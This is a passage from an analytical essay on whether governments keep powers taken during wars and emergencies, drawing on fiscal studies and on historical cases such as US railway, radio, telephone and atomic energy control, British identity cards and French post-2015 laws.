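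Their result supports the ratchet for a few enormous events and counts against it for ordinary wars. Even that support is weaker than a sample of four countries over nearly three centuries suggests. The same world wars struck all four countries, so the 1940s jumps in the four series are not independent evidence.

The economist Randall Holcombe reached a more sceptical conclusion about the United States. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined federal spending since 1800 and saw apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Holcombe then allowed for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the one before. Without the correction for serial correlation, ten years of high spending after a war look like ten separate pieces of evidence, when they may be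 one shock wearing off slowly. After these adjustments, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out, and both occurred close to a lasting change in the growth rate of federal spending early in the twentieth century.

A change in growth rate can easily be mistaken for a ratchet. Suppose spending grows by 2 per cent a year until 1917 and by 5 per cent a year from then on. Twenty years later it is nearly 80 per cent above the old trend, although it never jumped. Researchers will attribute that gap to the war if their test assumes a single constant trend, but not if it allows the trend to change.

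So Holcombe disagrees with Rasler and Thompson partly because they use the data to answer different questions. Treating war-related spending separately also matters a great deal for the Second World War, because the United States kept a large peacetime military afterward. A defender of the ratchet would call that military the war's main legacy. A critic would reply that the United States kept it to meet a new threat, the Soviet Union, so it was not a legacy of the war. No statistical method can settle which of them is right.

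Holcombe concludes that the puzzle is why the trend was so much steeper in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Higgs has a possible answer, since on the stronger version of the thesis, crises also drive the growth between them. But the federal income tax, the Progressive movement and the First World War all arrived within a few years of one another, and a single change in trend in one country cannot show which of them mattered. Holcombe's doubts about American spending seem justified, but they don't refute the thesis, because these data would look much the same whether crises caused the faster growth or merely coincided with it.

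In their study of the long-run growth of government spending, Gallegati and Tamberi treat Wagner's law of steadily rising spending and the displacement effect as complementary until the Second World War. They describe the upheavals of that period as times when spending grew faster.

### Recessions and rearmament

*Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found a ratchet in ordinary recessions similar to the one seen in world wars, which suggests that the thesis may also apply to smaller emergencies. In the rich countries of the OECD between 1975 and 1998, government spending rose relative to output during recessions and fell only part of the way back during expansions. The rise is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the ratio goes up whenever output drops. The incomplete fall is stronger evidence, because a recovery should reverse that effect. Hercowitz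 and Strawczynski say that this asymmetry partly explains the long rise in spending.

The broadest recent evidence concerns military build-ups. In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) assembled central government budgets for 20 countries from 1870 to 2022 and identified 114 booms in military spending, in peace and war. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly by borrowing, and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. They seldom cut social spending to fund either kind. Debt eventually fell, but tax rates and revenues stayed higher for 15 years or more.

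Marzian and Trebesch call this a lasting fiscal expansion. It is some of the best evidence for a ratchet in public finances, because they chose their episodes by the size of the military boom and not by what happened afterwards. But taxes that are still high after fifteen years may only be paying down war debt, and may fall once that is done. They show a ratchet only if they stay high after the debt is back to normal. Trebesch also expects NATO's current rearmament to burden taxpayers for the long term. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) compares this rearmament in size to those of the world wars and the Korean War.

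What a state keeps after a war may also depend on how it paid for the war. Queralt's *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* contrasts wars financed by taxes with wars financed by foreign loans. Taxing people to fight a war improves a government's ability to assess their wealth and check that they comply. Peacock and Wiseman noticed the same thing in Britain, where the wars brought lasting improvements in tax administration that would have been politically impossible earlier. A tax office can keep this skill even if tax rates later return to their earlier level, and a chart of tax rates would not show it. Officials who had spent two years inspecting AI companies might keep a similar skill after their inspection powers ended.

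### American government since 1950

Defenders of the ratchet often use a simpler comparison between a small government long ago and a large one today. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025), which opens a symposium on Higgs's work in the *Independent Review*, makes this comparison. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, and state and local employment rose from about 4.6 million in 1955 to about 20 million. Government spending rose from 13.4 per cent of national output in 1950 to more than 36 per cent in 2022. The *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules and notices, grew from some 9,500 pages to 90,402.

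Federal employment fell relative to population, from roughly 13 employees per thousand people in 1950 to roughly 9 in 2024, as the population grew from about 150 million to about 340 million. *The Fight for American Democracy* (2026), a fact sheet from the union NFFE, puts the civilian workforce outside the postal service at about 2 million, the same as in 1952. The union has an interest in defending its members, but Menchaca (2025), in *From Gore to DOGE*, similarly finds that the workforce has stayed between 2 and 2.3 million since the late 1960s.

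*Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, reports that the federal government lost about 220,000 civilian employees between January and November 2025. By the end of that year, federal civilian employees made up a smaller share of the employed workforce than at any time in records going back to the 1930s. By this measure, the United States has kept none of the growth in government from the Second World War or the Cold War. But the measure is poor, because it leaves out contractors and because a president can claim new powers while cutting staff.

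State and local employment did roughly double relative to population. But these governments mostly run schools, police forces and hospitals. They do not fight wars, so a theory of national emergencies does not easily explain why they grew most.

The other two figures also have problems. For the spending share, Hall and Yonk cite one international series and one that covers only federal outlays, so the figures for 1950 and 2022 may not measure the same thing. The number of pages in the *Federal Register* is at best a rough measure of regulation, because agencies must also publish repeals there. Even better figures would not support the argument, because data from two dates more than seventy years apart cannot show a jump or a partial fall.

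### Do civil liberties recover after an emergency?

Evidence on emergency powers is more relevant to Higgs's thesis than budget data, because he cares more about what a government may do than about how much it spends. States of emergency are common enough to study statistically. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in their book *State of Emergency* that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency at once.

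Bjørnskov and Voigt's chapter *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) bears most directly on the ratchet. They followed 850 emergencies around the world and measured how quickly each country regained its earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly. In others, recovery took a very long time and may never have happened in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more additional power during an emergency.

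This is probably the best single piece of evidence on whether crises normally produce a ratchet, and it suggests they don't. It also suggests that the size of the original grant of power matters, which is useful to anyone drafting emergency law, although countries that write generous emergency clauses may differ from others in other ways. As with the budget data, the choice of baseline is a problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt measure when a country returned to its old level, whereas the retention share is based on when it returned to its expected path. A country where liberties had been improving could regain its old level and still be behind its expected path, while one already sliding towards autocracy might never return to its old level, even without the emergency.

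Reverse causation of this sort complicates an alarming result about states of emergency. Using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The increase is relative, so if 4 democracies in 100 were eroding in ordinary times, 7 in 100 would be eroding under an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend on choices in the analysis.

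The earlier title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness as well as make it worse. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) provides evidence that emergency measures can be a symptom of democratic decline. It finds that countries whose democracies were already weakening were more likely to issue derogations, the formal notices by which a state suspends some of its duties under a human rights treaty. Yet the derogations, once issued, had a mitigating effect, so an emergency measure that goes through formal legal channels may do less damage than one that doesn't. Lührmann and Rooney's result also concerns decline while an emergency is in force, so it doesn't show how much of that decline remains once the emergency ends.

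Studying natural disasters avoids part of the problem, because a bad government cannot cause an earthquake. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic human rights suffered more after disasters in countries where it was easier to declare a state of emergency. To explain another, unexpected result, they suggest that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to gain power. Part of the problem remains, because a government still chooses whether to declare an emergency after an earthquake.

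People would cause an AI misuse disaster, which makes terrorism the closer comparison. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found that in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, declaring an emergency after terrorism generally led to substantially more government repression. Governments were less likely to declare one in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians declare emergencies simply because frightened citizens demand them. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. Emergency rule may be ineffective, or governments may declare it when they have good reason to expect more violence. If the second explanation is right, some of the repression that continues is a response to a continuing threat.

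Constitutional wording matters even where most governments are autocratic. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that governments there were more likely to increase repression after terrorism if the constitution gave them more discretion in emergencies. Constitutional guarantees are a less dependable protection. *State of Emergency* also reports that governments use the aftermath of terrorist attacks to reduce media freedom even where the constitution guarantees it.

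These studies make a good case that terrorism is often followed by a loss of liberty, but a weaker case that the loss is permanent. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that no robust body of theory or evidence supports the familiar claim that terrorism causes democracies to decline. It considers three ways terrorism might do so, and tentatively concludes that the growth of a repressive state apparatus and populist politics are likelier routes than emergency powers. If so, a country could end its state of emergency on schedule and still be left with a stronger security apparatus and more populist politics.

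### Which crises, and how much power?

The choice of cases can decide the answer before the research begins. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, the government takes no important new power in 60, takes some and gives it all back in 30, and keeps part of what it took in 10. A historian who studies only those last 10 will find a ratchet every time. One who studies all 40 expansions will find a ratchet in a quarter of cases, and one who studies all 100 crises will find it in a tenth.

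The quarter and the tenth are both correct. The tenth is the figure to use before an AI disaster, to judge how likely it is to lead to lasting control, and the quarter is the figure to use once a government has taken the powers. The ten cases alone are useful for showing how a ratchet works, but they can't show how often it happens.

Much of the writing on the ratchet starts with cases in which government power grew. Higgs did include the depression of the 1890s, which produced no ratchet, but the case studies in the 2025 symposium concern nuclear weapons, American policy towards China and the Covid-19 vaccine programme, and in all three the government had clearly expanded. A comparative study of emergencies and democratic erosion by the Israel Democracy Institute draws on countries such as Hungary, which became rapidly more autocratic from 2010, and India, where emergency measures in 2018–2019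 helped the government end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Such cases show what a determined leader can do with emergency powers, but not what usually follows an emergency.

Large datasets have the opposite weakness. A set of 850 emergencies will include many local floods and short-lived riots, and a government's quick return to normal after a flood is weak evidence of what it would do after an attack on the national power grid. Rasler and Thompson's contrast between global wars and other wars suggests that averages over all crises may hide the effects of the few that matter most, which are also too rare for reliable statistics.

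Nobody has a good index of state authority. A researcher could list a government's powers and count how many remain in force, but would have to decide whether a power to ration petrol counts for as much as a power to read private messages. Even a single power is hard to score, because a law that lets the police demand telephone records has the same wording whether they use it ten times a year or ten million times.

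Civil liberties scores are the nearest substitute, but they summarise a whole country, so one new surveillance order might not change them. Written law can also mislead. Bjørnskov and Voigt count an emergency as unconstitutional if, among other things, it lasts longer than the constitution allows. An index based on legal texts would treat such an emergency as over while officials were still using its powers. If the index relied on outside experts' judgement instead, it would miss any power the government kept secret.

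## Which wartime and emergency powers ended, and which stayed?

Without an index of state authority, the next best evidence is a list of named powers and when each one ended. Some of the most useful cases are pairs of powers that the same government took in the same war. The threat, the public mood and the politicians were the same for both, so if only one ended, the reason probably lies in the powers themselves.

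### Speech and secrets after the First World War

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. Most of it concerned spying and defence secrets, but one section made it a crime in wartime to obstruct recruitment or to spread false statements meant to harm the armed forces. The Sedition Act of May 1918 widened that section to allow up to twenty years in prison for "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the Constitution, the flag or military uniforms. Prosecutors charged more than 2,000 people under the two laws and convicted about half of them. Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a socialist, received ten years for a speech.

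The Sedition Act lasted less than three years. Congress repealed it on March 3, 1921, along with many other wartime measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, these included the first national emergency proclaimed by any president, which Woodrow Wilson had declared in February 1917 to deal with shipping.

The Espionage Act is still in force. Its provisions on secrets never had an end date, and the government's use of them peaked after World War I, the war that produced them. A researcher who checked in 1930 would have found them nearly dormant. Prosecutors rarely used the act against people who gave secrets to the press until 2009, but under Barack Obama they brought more such cases than under all earlier presidents combined.

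The obvious difference is that the Sedition Act threatened anyone who criticised the war in public, including newspaper editors, clergymen and union leaders, while the secrets provisions mostly affect officials and spies. But other facts complicate the comparison. The Sedition Act applied only in wartime, so the government gave up little by repealing it. Congress had also passed a narrower secrets law in 1911, and the United States would surely have had a stronger one by 1950 even without the war. The repeal also left the original 1917 section on wartime speech in place. In 1953 Congress extended that section for as long as President Truman's Korean War emergency lasted, and the emergency lasted much longer than the war.

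### Returning the railways

President Wilson's government took over US railways on December 28, 1917, because rival companies could not move war freight through the congested eastern ports. For 26 months a federal agency ran nearly all the main lines as one system, setting fares and wages. The law behind the takeover required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran them, asked Congress for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the owners got their railways back on March 1, 1920.

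The same statute that returned the railways gave federal regulators much more power over them. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887, could now set minimum as well as maximum rates. Companies needed its approval to issue shares, build a line or abandon one. It could also take half of any profit above 6 per cent, until Congress repealed that rule in 1933. Most of the other powers lasted until Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, and the commission closed at the end of 1995.

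The government stopped running the railways after two years but supervised them more closely for sixty. It is debatable how much of that supervision counts as a ratchet. Congress had been strengthening the commission since 1906, and many railway companies were bankrupt before the war, so some new regulation was likely anyway. Congress also debated the 1920 law as a permanent reform, and nobody had promised that it would be temporary. Still, the owners would probably have fought the 1920 terms harder if they had not been trying to get their property back.

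### Prices and pay packets

In January 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War, Congress gave a new agency, the Office of Price Administration, the power to fix prices and rents. By 1943 it controlled the prices of most of what Americans bought, with tens of thousands of paid staff and many more volunteers who checked prices in shops. Polls in early 1946 found that most people wanted price control to continue. It ended anyway, which suggests that public support and a large staff are not enough to preserve an emergency power.

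Federal price control was gone by the end of 1946, apart from controls on rents, sugar and rice. The law expired on June 30, after Truman vetoed a weak extension, and prices jumped. Congress restored a weaker version in late July. Farmers then held back their cattle until prices were freed, meat disappeared from the shops, and Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. After his party lost the midterm elections in November, he ended nearly all the rest. Manufacturers and farmers had organised against the controls and were also able to make them fail. Higgs could reply that the idea survived, because Congress authorised price controls again for the Korean War and Richard Nixon imposed them in 1971. Both sets of controls also ended within about three years.

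Income tax withholding began in the same war and never ended. Until then, people paid tax on last year's income in instalments. From January 1943 employers deducted a special Victory Tax from wages, and from July they deducted ordinary income tax too. Congress folded the Victory Tax into the ordinary income tax in 1944 but kept the method of collecting it. (An earlier experiment had gone the other way. Congress introduced a limited form of withholding in 1913 and dropped it in 1917, in the middle of a war.)

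Withholding made it practical to tax people who had no savings to pay a yearly bill. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939, nearly 43 million in 1945, and more than 35 million in 1950, so about four-fifths of the wartime increase remained. That fraction overstates how much of the war's effect lasted, because inflation and rising wages would have brought many people into the tax even without a war.

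Tax withholding lasted even though it affects almost everyone, unlike the Espionage Act, so powers that fall on many people can also last. But withholding makes the tax less noticeable, because workers never hold the money and employers do the work of paying it. Unlike the wartime price lists, it was also useful for purposes unconnected with the war.

### British identity cards

Britain registered its whole population on a single night in September 1939 and issued about 46 million identity cards. Ministers wanted them for conscription, security and food rationing. By 1950 some 39 government agencies were using the register, and police officers regularly demanded the card in routine encounters.

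A police stop helped to end Britain's wartime identity cards. In December 1950 a constable stopped Clarence Willcock, a motorist in north London, and asked for his card. Willcock refused to show it and was convicted. The High Court upheld the conviction in 1951, but Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for using a wartime security law for everyday purposes and said the practice turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Winston Churchill's Conservatives won the election that autumn and abolished the cards in February 1952, more than two years before food rationing ended.

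The identity cards had outlived the war by nearly seven years. They had no fixed end date, dozens of agencies found them useful, and the Labour government saw no reason to end them. An account based on inertia and officials' habits would predict this. But a new majority that wanted to abolish the cards needed nobody else's consent, and every adult in the country knew exactly what the power was. Even so, the registration numbers became National Health Service numbers and stayed in use for decades.

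### Four forgotten emergencies

American emergency declarations have a worse record, mainly because they were easy to forget. In 1952 Truman ended the two national emergencies that Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed before the United States entered the Second World War, and Congress let the last powers that depended on them expire in August 1953. But Truman left in place the emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950 for the Korean War, and it continued for 25 years after the fighting stopped in 1953.

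Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's emergency in 1968 to restrict American investment abroad, and Nixon used it in 1971 to suspend a law on construction workers' wages. Some members of Congress complained, but Congress did not act until the Vietnam War made senators worry about presidential power in general. In 1972 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican, to study how to end the emergency.

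The committee discovered three more. Roosevelt's banking emergency of March 1933 was still in force, as were two that Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and over foreign trade and the currency in 1971. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress seem hardly to have known about these three before the committee's research. No one had a current list of the powers that an emergency unlocked, so the staff made one by searching the federal code on Air Force computer tapes for phrases such as "national defense" and "invasion", and checking the results by hand. They found 470 provisions, and a single declaration activated all those that required one. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) observed that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule. The president's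 available powers included seizing property, controlling transport and communications, and restricting travel.

The banking emergency of 1933 is some of the clearest evidence that emergency powers can last through inertia. No lobby fought to preserve it, and hardly anyone remembered it. It lasted because no law required anyone to end it. The emergency is weaker evidence that Americans were less free, because presidents left most of the 470 emergency provisions unused.

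### The National Emergencies Act since 1976

The committee's work led to one of the largest deliberate rollbacks of government power in American history. In September 1976 the U.S. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which two years later ended the powers based on all four emergencies. The act also required the president to publish any future declaration of emergency, and each new emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could vote to end an emergency at any time, but since the changes that followed *Chadha*, the president can veto such a resolution.

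Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, fourteen months after the old powers expired, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. Yearly expiry has been a weak check because the president who decides whether to renew the powers also holds them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a newsletter article, notes that the act's drafters did not expect presidents simply to renew everything. Congress has not been much of a check either. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

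The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year. Another 34 had clearly ended, and the status of the remaining 10 is uncertain, usually because nobody formally ended or renewed them. In August the president declared one more, to protect the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026), so about 48 are probably in force now. At least 30 were in force in February 2019 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019).

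Most of these declarations are not examples of a ratchet. The great majority rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use to freeze foreign assets and block trade. An emergency over Belarus or Mali is a routine way to impose sanctions. It doesn't follow a sudden rise in state power at home, so there is no peak for power to fall back from. Some declarations have hardly any content left. Barack Obama ended the working provisions of an Iraq emergency in 2014, but presidents have kept renewing the declaration. A power can also outlast its declaration. Five of the 34 emergencies that ended were about export controls, and a sixth, from 2001, is still in force.

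Only four declarations on the list clearly followed a sudden disaster or disease outbreak inside the United States, which makes them a better test of the thesis than the others. George W. Bush suspended wage rules for construction workers after Hurricane Katrina in September 2005 and restored them eight weeks later, under pressure from unions and members of his own party. The swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed when nobody renewed it. The COVID-19 emergency, the only one on the list that Congress itself ended, lasted from March 2020 to April 2023. Only the emergency declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 has lasted, because Bush's successors kept renewing it. It allows the president to call up military reservists, among other things. Three of the four ended, which agrees with Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that many countries recover their liberties quickly,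 though four cases are too few to prove much.

A more worrying change is the recent rise in presidential orders that mention an emergency. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) counts those that do not rely on the 1977 sanctions law. Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor had issued in four or eight years. Diamond, who works for an environmental law group, focuses on the "energy emergency" that Trump declared on returning to office in January 2025. Federal agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration obstructs wind power, which makes little sense if the country is short of energy. The count is crude, since presidents may simply use the word more often than they did. But Diamond's description resembles Gross's account of how Israeli ministers came to use emergency regulations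 routinely. In both countries, the lasting change is a method of governing, which no particular crisis explains.

Courts have limited some of these powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the sanctions law did not authorise Trump's worldwide tariffs, and he withdrew them the same day. A month later he renewed the trade emergency he had used to justify them.

### France after November 2015

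On the night of November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. Under a law dating from the Algerian War, the declaration let officials search homes and put people under house arrest without first asking a judge. They carried out more than 4,000 searches and confined more than 400 people to their homes, including 24 climate activists before a United Nations summit in Paris.

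France's state of emergency could continue only if parliament voted to extend it, which it did six times. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had voted for six more months. As in Israel, continuing attacks make it hard to say that the power outlasted the threat.

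Emmanuel Macron's government ended the emergency on November 1, 2017, but first it moved milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials can still search a home to prevent terrorism, but only if a judge approves the search beforehand. They can still restrict a suspect's movements, but only to an area no smaller than a town. They can also close places of worship that promote terrorism and set up security zones around public events. Parliament set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021.

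France therefore fits Higgs's definition better than most of the American cases. It also fits his suggestion that giving up some powers makes it easier to keep others, since ministers presented the new law as the way to end the emergency. Yet the retained powers are much weaker than the originals, officials used them far less often in the first year, and the legislature voted for them twice in calmer conditions. Someone who thinks France learned something in 2015 about the danger it faced could call keeping them a correction. Alternatively, legislators may have kept them for fear of being blamed for the next attack if they abolished them.

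### After September 11 and after COVID-19

The record on surveillance powers since September 11 is mixed, although City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* argues that executive power has only expanded. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators obtain almost any business record with a court order, and the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, and in March 2020 it let the section lapse, except for investigations already under way. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 law that grew out of a secret programme begun after the attacks, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress renewed it three times, then let it lapse on June 12, 2026.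 Collection continues because court orders issued before the lapse stay valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. As of November 18, it was unsettled whether Congress would restore the power through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

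Most COVID-19 measures ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 contained 40 temporary provisions on matters controlled by the government in London, and 36 of them had lapsed within about two years. The four that ministers extended dealt mainly with inquests and video hearings in court. But the lockdowns themselves were imposed under a 1984 public health law that is still in force. In the United States, at least 26 states had passed laws weakening public health authorities by late 2021, leaving some officials with less power than before the pandemic.

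### What the ended powers had in common

| Power | Began | Peak | What remained | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Sedition Act | May 1918 | 1918 | The narrower 1917 offence of harmful wartime speech | Under 3 years |
| US Espionage Act (secrets) | June 1917 | Press leak cases after 2009 | All the main provisions | Still in force after 109 years |
| Federal operation of US railways | December 1917 | 1918–1919 | No federal operation | 26 months |
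| Wider US railway regulation | February 1920 | 1920s | Most of it until 1980 | 60 years |
| US price controls | January 1942 | 1943–1945 | Controls on rents, sugar and rice | Under 5 years |
| US income tax withholding | January 1943 | No fall from a peak | All of it | Still in force after 83 years |
| British identity cards | September 1939 | 1940s | Registration numbers | 12 years |
| Four US emergencies | 1933–1971 | All four in force, 1971–1978 | No general emergency powers | 7 to 45 years |
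| US emergency over September 11 | September 2001 | Early 2000s | The declaration and its military powers | Renewed yearly for over two decades |
| French state of emergency | November 2015 | Winter of 2015–2016 | Four milder powers, now permanent | 2 years |
| Section 215 | October 2001 | Bulk collection, 2006–2015 | Old investigations and a narrower records power | 18 years |
| Section 702 | July 2008 | No clear peak | Collection under existing court orders | Lapsed after 18 years |
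| UK temporary COVID-19 provisions | March 2020 | 2020–2021 | 4 of 40 | 2 years |

Several of these cases were chosen for contrast, so the table cannot show how often emergency powers end, but it does suggest which kinds end. Powers to command a whole industry, or to make the entire population visibly change its behaviour, ended fairly quickly. Governments gave up running railways, fixing prices and checking identity cards, even where officials or a majority of the public wanted to continue. The powers that lasted mostly let a government collect taxes, messages or records, or act against a small number of people. Several of the visible powers gave way to less visible ones, as when governments regulated the railways after returning them to their owners.

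This roughly matches what inertia would predict, but end dates seem to matter less than that account implies. Section 702 always had an expiry date and still lasted 18 years. The French powers also had one, but parliament removed it. British identity cards ended without one. In these three cases, at least, it mattered more whether ordinary people could see the power and resented it. Section 215 fits this pattern, because Congress renewed it repeatedly while the bulk collection was secret and stopped that collection two years after the public found out.

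## What happened when governments took emergency control of a technology?

In the earliest American cases, radio and the telephone, the government gave back almost all of what it had taken. It did so even though a new technology might be harder to give back than things that were already familiar, such as railways, prices and identity cards. Nobody knows what a new technology will turn into, and officials can always point to a danger that hasn't arrived yet.

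### The Navy's bid for radio

In 1917 radio was about twenty years old and useful mainly to ships. A 1912 law already let the president close stations or take them over in wartime, but the Navy wanted to own them in peacetime too. In December 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and license no more. He complained of duplicated effort and interference between stations. Officials also feared that Britain would dominate radio as it dominated undersea cables, since the one important American radio company belonged to British Marconi. Howeth (1963) gives the Navy's account in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*.

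The U.S. Navy took control of the country's radio stations on April 7, 1917, the day after the declaration of war, and amateurs had to shut theirs down. Eight days earlier, in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, Daniels (1917) had again asked for power to buy and run stations "in peace and war". Congress never granted that power, but the Navy bought most of the stations anyway, citing wartime necessity. By December 1918 it owned all but sixteen of the commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald (1918).

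After the war, Daniels asked Congress to make the monopoly permanent. One congressman accused the Navy of buying the stations without consent, and Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On January 16, 1919, the House committee unanimously shelved the bill, although its chairman had sponsored it. Amateurs returned to the air that autumn, and the stations went back to their owners on March 1, 1920.

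The Navy kept a small power to carry commercial messages through its stations in places that had no adequate private service. Congress granted this for two years in 1920, extended it twice and made it permanent in 1927. The Navy also got much of what it had wanted, even though the government gave up ownership. After the bill failed, officials other than Daniels helped set up the Radio Corporation of America, a strong American-owned company that absorbed Marconi's American business and ended British control.

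### A year of government telephones

Little happened to trigger the telephone takeover. Telegraph workers were threatening to strike in the summer of 1918, and officials spoke of spies on the lines, but the country had already been at war for over a year without the government needing to run the telephones. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had been arguing for public ownership since 1913. The only witnesses at the House hearing were Burleson and two other officials known to favour a permanent takeover (Janson and Yoo 2013, *The Wires Go to War*).

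Congress had ignored a bill for permanent control that January. It passed this one, by 222 votes to 4 in the House, because President Wilson asked for it and it would lapse when a peace treaty was ratified. Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. He used it six days after signing the law, and the Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph companies at the end of July.

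Burleson expected good management to make the arrangement permanent, but government operation went badly. The Post Office introduced a charge of up to $15 for connecting a telephone, then raised long-distance and local rates by roughly $50 million in all. Operators in New England went on strike in April 1919. State regulators, who normally set local rates, won injunctions against some of the increases but lost in the Supreme Court that June. Even with higher rates, the system ran at a loss, and the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover it.

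By the time Congress held hearings on returning the lines to private control, the telephone companies, the state regulators and the telegraph workers' representative all supported it. On June 5 Burleson told the companies to resume running the lines for their own account (Utah Digital Newspapers, *Wire Systems Are in Owners Hands*). Congress ended the remaining federal control at midnight on July 31, exactly a year after it began.

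AT&T, the largest company, did rather well out of the year. It kept a smaller version of the connection charge it had long wanted, and Burleson had encouraged rival companies to merge. Janson and Yoo think this helped AT&T regain its monopoly. The state may have come out weaker, which would make the retention share negative. The episode discredited public ownership of telephones for good, at a time when nearly every other major country had it, and Janson and Yoo suggest that it also made Congress and the courts less willing to give federal regulators power over local rates.

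The radio and telephone cases aren't really independent evidence, because the same Congress dealt with both after the same war and election. But they show that officials can plan from the start to keep an emergency power and still fail completely. Burleson and Daniels both needed a new law to keep control, and neither could get one.

### Atomic energy

Atomic energy is the fullest American example of securitized control, but its secrecy began without a government order. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements of graphite, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen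 the American results, so the early secrecy may have done some good.

The Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and built it. After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. A draft bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators struggled to separate the two. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, restricted nearly all information of both kinds.

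The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all reactors and of the plants that made fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors). It allowed no commercial use and took atomic inventions out of the normal patent system. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from the NRC, the present nuclear regulator, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly".

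It also created a category of secret called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Ordinary American information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A private citizen with no connection to the government could in principle work out a piece of Restricted Data at home and have no right to possess it.

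Civilian leaders hoped to loosen this system early. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, wanted to develop peaceful uses of the atom, but the Cold War turned most of the commission's resources to weapons. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) reports that after the first Soviet test in 1949, the government decided to develop the hydrogen bomb and spent three billion dollars on new plants. It did so even though losing the American monopoly on the bomb might have been a reason to relax control.

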